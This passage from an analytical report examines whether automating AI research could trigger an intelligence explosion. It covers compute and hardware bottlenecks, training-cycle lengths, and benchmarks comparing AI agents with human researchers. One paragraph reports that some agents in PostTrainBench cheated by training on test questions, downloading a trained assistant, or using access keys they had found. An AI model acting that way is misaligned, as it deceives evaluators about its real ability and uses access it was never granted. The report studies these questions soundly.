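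Forethought replies that if frontier-sized experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it apparently didn't. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen.

I find two weaknesses in this reply.

The decline was worldwide, but a leading laboratory may have avoided it. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or 16- to 25-fold every two years. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the company could probably run nearly as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

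Measured algorithmic progress can also come from larger training runs instead of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer who keeps using one modern design with ever more compute. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Steady progress during years of rapid growth in compute is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

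Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments. They could choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but a gain of that size from ability alone would be hard to explain if computing power were already the main limit on progress. But if one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect selection could make a fixed number of experiments at most ten times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from ideas better than today's successes.

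Some improvements hardly need large experiments. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several efficiency improvements to the software that runs OpenAI's models. Engineers can check such changes in a short test, without training a new frontier model. Other gains come from giving a trained model better tools or more time to think. Forethought argues that a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it blocked every such route. But the largest gains Gundlach and colleagues found came from changes whose value grew with scale.

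Cunningham and colleagues interpret that history more hopefully. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software progress alone could produce in less than a year the same gains as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold. The replies to the bottleneck argument make it hard to believe that research can speed up only slightly, such as by a factor of two, but they give much less reason to think the speedup has no limit.

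### When the supply of chips grows

Laboratories will be able to get more chips over time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. AI could speed up this growth by helping to design chips that do more computation for the same money, helping to build and run the factories that make them, and earning revenue that pays for more of them.

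*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a model of the whole economy that combines feedback through hardware, software and investment. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that output goes to infinity in finite time, if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause this, and automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate.

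Hardware research matters most in this model because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other fields. Automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. AI that is good at designing chips could therefore loosen any limit that compute places on software research.

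The 13 percent threshold is low partly because the model makes the strong assumption that σ between tasks is 1, so tasks that only people can do never cap output. With a lower σ, growth would eventually fade unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. Just above the threshold, explosive growth might also take many decades to begin. In an illustrative calculation with fully automated software research and a little automation elsewhere, output goes to infinity within six years, again assuming no bottlenecks.

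Hardware feedback is slower than software feedback. A laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. A new chip design helps only after a factory has produced it in large numbers and a data center has installed it. AI can shorten the design work, but this doesn't make concrete set or machines arrive much sooner.

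More revenue can increase a company's computing power faster, because the company can rent chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power is probably outside the frontier laboratories, and SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A laboratory could therefore grow for a while by outbidding other users, but further growth would depend on new production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects a large acceleration to require dramatic changes in the economy. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

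These slower loops, which run through chips, data and revenue, could still decide whether progress accelerates. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, the strengths of all the loops are added together, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. They estimate the software loop at about 0.59, so the slower loops would need to contribute only about 0.41 more. Nobody has measured the slower loops well enough to say whether they do.

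More chips won't necessarily ease the shortage of experiments. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and also doubles the size of its final training runs, it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. The larger run produces a better model, but researchers wait as long as before for experimental results. To relieve the bottleneck, the laboratory would have to increase its computing power for experiments faster than the size of its largest runs.

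### How to measure σ

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare how much each team improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Using AI researchers instead of people would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

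The survey is unlikely to settle the matter, because managers couldn't reliably tell apart the effects of different values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1 and 46 percent if it is 2. With 100 times as many researchers, effort would rise about twofold, tenfold or 30-fold, and even a rough experiment could distinguish these. A laboratory can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it can run 100 times as many AI agents, so the version with AI labor is the most promising.

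A trial that varies labor and compute on models of one size would not show whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the trial with larger target models and the same experimental budget. If progress slowed in proportion to the target's size, Whitfill and Wu's second model would be closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill suggest a related test of how often improvements found in small runs also work in large ones, though only companies with enough chips for a frontier training run could do it in full.

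Company records may already contain some of the evidence. If a laboratory published how much compute it used each year for experiments and for final runs, those figures could replace the weakest assumption in the only estimates of σ for AI research.

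## Training time and the length of each cycle

A laboratory with all the chips it wanted for experiments would still have to wait for its models to train. A better design doesn't help with research until the developer has trained a model that uses it, tested the model and put it to work. The feedback loop therefore runs in cycles, and the length of one cycle is the generation time.

The example cycle lengths in Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, range from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, usually takes less time. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds.

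### Why smooth equations run to infinity

The growth equation for full automation has no generation time in it. Every gain in software helps with the next one immediately:

dA/dt = cA^q, where q = 1 + λ − β

Ord writes this exponent as r, but this report uses q to avoid confusion with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both q and r pass 1 when λ equals β, but they differ elsewhere.

If q is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. In the accelerating example for full automation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the infinitely many later doublings all fit into the next 14.5 months. In an equation of this form, any growth faster than exponential therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

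In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. According to his model, if yearly spending on AI could initially buy a tenth of the human community's capacity, the combined community would become infinite in about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

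*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, models computers as producing the knowledge that makes computers better. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches infinity if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 is enough for growth to reach infinity.

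He also found an exception:

dA/dt = A(1 + log A)

Here growth is much faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n and the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum. This exception is narrow in smooth models. Squaring the (1 + log A) term, for example, restores the singularity.

### What changes when progress comes in steps

Ord shows that when improvements arrive one cycle at a time, capability normally stays finite, even under a rule that would make it infinite if growth were continuous. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time. In separate cycles, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, so growth is explosive but every value is finite. Capability can become infinite by some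 date only if the developer completes infinitely many cycles before then, which requires the cycles to keep getting shorter.

If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability it brings, Ord's theorem says that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if:

ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

A singularity requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the total capability gain to grow without limit. Larger gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, even if every cycle multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. With cycles of 1/n^1.01 of a year, a singularity occurs even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability.

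Three cases show the difference. In each case, the first cycle takes 13 weeks, about the length of a frontier training run, and every cycle raises capability by 10 percent.

| Length of cycles | End of fourth cycle | Cycles completed in 52 weeks | Capability after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 weeks | Week 52 | 4 | 1.5 times the start |
| Halves every time | Week 24.4 | Infinitely many, all by week 26 | Infinite |
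| Halves until it reaches one week | Week 24.4 | 31 | 19 times the start |

If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, the cycles last 13, 6.5, 3.25 weeks and so on, and they add up to 26 weeks. The tenth cycle takes about four hours and the twentieth takes 15 seconds. Nobody could train and test a frontier model that quickly, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

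If no cycle can take less than a week, the first four cycles are the same as before, but after that the company completes one cycle a week. Growth is exponential again, at 13 times the original pace.

### Does a minimum cycle length prevent an explosion?

A minimum cycle length rules out a literal singularity, but the case for human-level AI research ability as a trigger doesn't depend on one. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. If each one-week cycle achieved as much as a 13-week cycle did, a company would make 13 years of progress at the old pace in a single year. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but achieving that much in each cycle may be harder than shortening the cycles.

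A floor on cycle length does affect when the acceleration happens. In a sequence that Ord finds plausible, each cycle raises capability by the same proportion. Growth starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter. When they can't get any shorter, fully automated research continues at a steady and much faster exponential rate, until capability approaches some limit and levels off. On this path, full automation comes near the end of the acceleration, though human-level ability would still matter a great deal because progress would then be at its fastest.

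Progress can also accelerate without shorter cycles if each cycle brings a larger gain than the last. Automated researchers might accumulate far more improvements during a three-month training run than people could, and put them all into the next model. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much a fixed delay limits this kind of acceleration. In this model an improvement takes a time τ to feed back into research, and a reproduction number, R, compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. No matter how much research effort a company adds, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than:

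ln R / τ

If R is 2 and τ is six months, the effect doubles at most once every six months. To double it every three months, the company would have to halve the delay or raise R to 4.

Even so, a fixed six-month delay can still allow a very fast transition. Burtsev simulated the transition from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence with that delay. It took 72 years without feedback and about five months with the strongest feedback tested. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes rather than deriving them from data, so the five-month result is not a forecast.

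Ord's theorem also implies that an explosion is harder to recognize from measurements. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on all the later cycles, so a strong feedback loop today is only limited evidence about where progress will end up. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for post-training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

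The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon would become infinite for a model that never failed the kind of task METR tests, even if the model lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

### Can training runs get shorter?

The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explain in *The longest training run* that a very long run produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. They estimate that runs stop being worthwhile after 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate to about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

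The limit gets shorter as progress speeds up. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts a month later, it loses a month of training but gets more out of each remaining month. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length is:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, with hardware improving at the same rate as before, the same calculation would give:

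1 / (10 × ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.09 years, or about a month

A company would then have a strong reason to shorten its training runs even if it only cared about having the best model.

A company could use better algorithms to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade-off to argue that retraining would slow acceleration without stopping it. Its central assumption is that software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well would take one more doubling. The whole cycle would then need six doublings to become twice as fast, so acceleration would take about 20 percent longer. In an extreme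 case where one doubling is enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number to two, a much bigger delay.

The estimate of 20 percent assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, the runs could still be long. Forethought modeled this case with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and calculated how many months it would take capability to reach infinity:

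| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The delay would probably be longer for a company that has to train each model from scratch, because a new model contributes nothing until it is ready. Forethought's model instead continually retrains a single system, so each day of training immediately makes the AI researchers a little better. If each model is trained from scratch, Ord's theorem implies that capability could reach infinity only if the time needed to produce a new model shrank toward zero. The table is therefore better evidence of how much retraining slows progress than of when an explosion would end.

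Using efficiency gains to save time also has limits. Extra chips can't shorten the successive steps in a training run, just as they can't in an experiment. Trammell points out that developers would need technical advances such as faster-running chips. Testing a new model also takes time, and a company may not want to rush if it hopes to find dangerous faults before letting the model design a successor.

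### Can the fast loops carry progress?

Fine-tuning, better tools and lower running costs all improve an AI system without retraining it from scratch. Eth and Davidson argue that workarounds for long training runs could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Chan and colleagues list post-training among the possible workarounds, but say it is unclear how much it can improve systems. They also say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

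Making models cheaper to run is the most direct route, because it enlarges the AI workforce as soon as the company installs the new software. This feedback loop involves no training run, so it could repeat quickly for as long as engineers kept finding such gains. But past some point, making a given model cheaper to run would also make it less capable.

Ord expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains early, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may find some improvements, but it is very unlikely to improve without limit while the underlying model stays the same. In the theorem's terms, scaffold changes take very little time, but their gains probably add up to a finite total. New training runs can keep adding capability for much longer, but each one takes weeks or months.

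The fast loops could still make a large difference between training runs. If a company trains a new model every 13 weeks, and each is twice as capable as the last, capability rises 16-fold in a year. Suppose quick improvements also make each model 50 percent better before the next one arrives. If the company has to find these improvements again for every model, the total rises only to 24-fold. If they carry over, as a better training method or a more efficient way of running models might, each model is three times as capable as the last and the total is 81-fold.

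Faster research between training runs could also improve the next model, since work on a model's successor can continue while that model trains. Fast research loops are therefore unlikely to replace new training runs, but they could help each run produce a much larger improvement.

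## How AI compares with human researchers today

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how much of the research AI can do. Nobody has tested AI on the whole job, but researchers have compared it with people on separate stages of the work, from speeding up a given piece of code to deciding which questions are worth studying.

### Speeding up code and training models

Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Three fourfold speed-ups in a row would multiply to 64-fold, so the newer model achieved almost as much as that.

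This is AI's clearest lead over people, but it doesn't mean that AI could make a company's real training runs 52 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and a company's engineers have probably removed most of the waste from their own. The human figure also covers one working day at most, and a researcher with a week might get much further.

AI does less well when the goal is broader. In *PostTrainBench*, agents start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and try to turn it into a useful assistant through post-training. The best agent averaged 23.2 percent across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1 percent for the assistants that the base models' developers had released. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did better than the developers on one narrow skill, getting a model to call software functions correctly. It trained a small Google model to score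 89 percent, while Google's own version scored 67 percent.

The developers had teams and far larger budgets, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max is now about a year old. Still, the gap between the two results fits Nathan Lambert's argument that the hard part of post-training is improving many abilities without damaging others. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading an already trained assistant or using access keys they had found, so a high score isn't always evidence of research ability.

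### Running a project that someone else has set

Anthropic has also compared Claude with people on an entire research project, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how far each group closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

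People chose the problem and the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a common problem with ideas tested on small models. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming a 40-hour week. The result therefore shows how much a group of agents can get done, but not that an agent is as productive per hour as a researcher.

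Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to rid small models of ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked the score. For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented.

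After an average of 6.4 hours of work, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities. In ordinary research, they would have seen this and tried something else. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the test as a direct comparison.

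The agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, which tested whether human guidance helps. The human ideas didn't improve the results.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, a week's work by two researchers on the supervision problem would have cost about $12,000. The agents' work cost a little more but closed four times as much of the gap. For projects like these, cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle to human-level AI research ability.

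### Designing experiments

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage over AI in research taste. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (deciding how to tackle it).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste with eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested described an experiment, and a separate AI coder wrote the code, ran it on a single chip, and reported the result. The model then chose its next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coder and the same limits.

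The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

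The comparison is demanding for the models because it sets their average attempt against the best expert's. If the result carried over to real research, Opus 5.5 could complete a month's series of experiments in about 13 days. Better judgment would then partly make up for a shortage of experimental compute.

Extra thinking might help in the same way. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but its total cost rose by 53 percent. The efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

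The multiplier also overstates how complete the lead is. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore come less from reaching better results than from reaching good ones sooner.

The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores in a variation on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version.

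Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods, had none either. The test therefore gives no evidence that people are more original under these conditions. It also can't show whether AI could invent something like the transformer, since 40 hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to do that.

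### Choosing the next step

Real projects involve many smaller decisions about what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its own researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and that of Mythos Preview, a few months later, 64 percent of the time.

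But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

Suppose these rates held generally, and x is the share of moments when the researcher chooses badly. A model that made every decision would do better than the researcher more than half the time only if:

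0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5, or x > 0.68

Researchers at a leading company presumably don't make two thirds of their decisions badly. A model could still be a useful adviser because a person can ignore its bad suggestions, but these results don't support letting it run an investigation alone.

No second researcher tried the same moments, and another expert might also have struggled to improve on a colleague's good decisions. The test is therefore better for comparing successive models than for measuring how far models are from human level.

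### Choosing what to study

The evidence on strategic taste is less favorable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart. It estimates that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent.

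With so few comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a score of 60 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little thinking and couldn't search the web.

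The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was only 53 percent. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whose choices would have led to better research. Models can do better when they are judged against actual results. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were sometimes more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

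Coming up with a good proposal is harder than choosing between two. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The study covered more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. Researchers don't all work on the same things, so the human benchmark was how closely the 2026 papers resembled each other. The agents' proposals reached only 18 percent of that level. The agents often found the problems researchers were working on, but seldom the specific methods.

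When experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, they rated the AI proposals as less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were generally not good ideas that people had missed. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't come close to closing the gap, which casts doubt on the idea that millions of AI researchers could make up for poor judgment.

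These results are weaker evidence about the best models, because Zhong and colleagues used several small, cheap ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The 2026 papers could also draw on new work that the agents couldn't read.

The weakness in methods seems to conflict with TasteVal, where the best models were good at deciding how to tackle a problem. One likely reason is that models in TasteVal could run an experiment and learn from it, while the agents in IdeaTaste had to commit to a plan without testing anything. Stronger models may also be better planners. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

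Recognizing a flawed plan before running it would also save a lot of computing power. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had scored for soundness. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models rated unsound ideas as sound.

### Carrying out open-ended research

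The test that Salvaggio described comes closest to covering a researcher's whole job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. They made little progress, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents failed to back out of dead ends, misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, managed their resources poorly and drifted away from their instructions.

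Two papers are a small sample. Authors who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy, but they know the problem better than an ordinary reviewer does. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. That is a lower standard, because the system could choose any question it was able to answer.

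AI has weaknesses besides judgment. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research-debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts at designing experiments in TasteVal, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Both findings can be true, because a researcher also has to find a worthwhile problem, work without a clear score and know when to start again.

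Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the other results.

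### Is the gap in research taste permanent?

Anthropic takes two possibilities seriously. More data and computing power might be unable to produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or that judgment might be one more skill that AI acquires late.

The second possibility has already come true for one part of research taste, designing experiments. The best model was far worse than experts at this in 2023 but was ahead of them by September 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this improvement may have been a side effect of general progress, in which case AI companies could speed it up by training for it directly. Tasks like theirs would suit such training because they give a clear score within hours.

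Training models to choose research problems is much harder. The result of a choice may take months to appear, and nobody finds out what would have happened if they had chosen a different problem. Companies could instead train models to imitate experts' preferences, but experts often disagree. General progress in AI hasn't obviously helped either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at other work, but they scored near chance on TASTE.

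Models are slowly improving at another kind of judgment, predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Since GPT-4 Turbo, the models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score will be the same as last time and making the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

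The evidence shows that AI can exercise at least some research taste, but not when, or whether, it will choose problems as well as the best researchers do. A better test would have experts and models each choose problems, have the same AI agents work on all of them, and compare the results. Until recently, this would have taken years of researchers' time, but agents can now run projects well enough to make it practical for at least some kinds of research.

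### Is there a single human-level point?

These results make it hard to name a single date when AI reaches human level at research. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude passed what a skilled person can do in a day at speeding up code. Opus 4.8 roughly matched the best experts at designing experiments, and Opus 5.5 beat them. AI is still behind human researchers in open-ended research.

Human-level AI research ability includes every stage of the work, so AI will reach it only when it catches up with people at its weakest stage. By then it will probably be far better than people at most other stages. The system in the original argument, which simply matches a human researcher, may therefore never exist.

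Because AI's abilities are so uneven, some of the acceleration comes before AI reaches human level at everything. By Amdahl's law, research could still speed up sharply at the end if the last gap closes suddenly. But if AI learns to choose research problems as gradually as it learned to design experiments, which took about three years from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, people will hand over those choices a few at a time.

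OpenAI's goals also have two stages. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually works on a problem someone else has chosen, and the agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested can already do some of this work. The second goal is much harder, because a researcher also has to choose the problem. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's date, but a system that can complete such projects could still be bad at choosing them.

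## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI has greatly increased how much code AI companies produce, but has had less effect on how fast their models improve. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so a researcher who produces eight times as much code doesn't get eight times as much research done. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a laboratory whose researchers get twice as much done doesn't improve its software twice as fast. And part of each new model's gain in capability comes from a larger training run rather than from better research.

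Companies can most easily measure the first stage. But whether AI research can feed on itself depends on the last.

### Code and the division of work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic probably undercounts Claude's share, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools. Its leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

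A high share doesn't prove that work has sped up, since Claude could write 80 percent of the code while the total stayed the same. But the total has risen steeply. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), the amount of code per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

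The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This measure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a count of lines of code, although the tasks that need little supervision may be the easier ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. An hour of an agent's running time may accomplish much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's work, so these numbers don't mean that OpenAI's research labor has quadrupled.

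Other figures in the report are closer to research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, though the company's computing power also grew greatly over that period. Researchers asked other teams for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours for them. This suggests that agents have reduced a source of delay.

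People still direct much of the work at OpenAI. In more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of an automated research intern, but it expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

### How much more do researchers get done?

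In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for basic details about the survey, including the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

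An earlier staff survey at Anthropic had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report used the survey and found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge their own productivity.

In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to doubt surveys.

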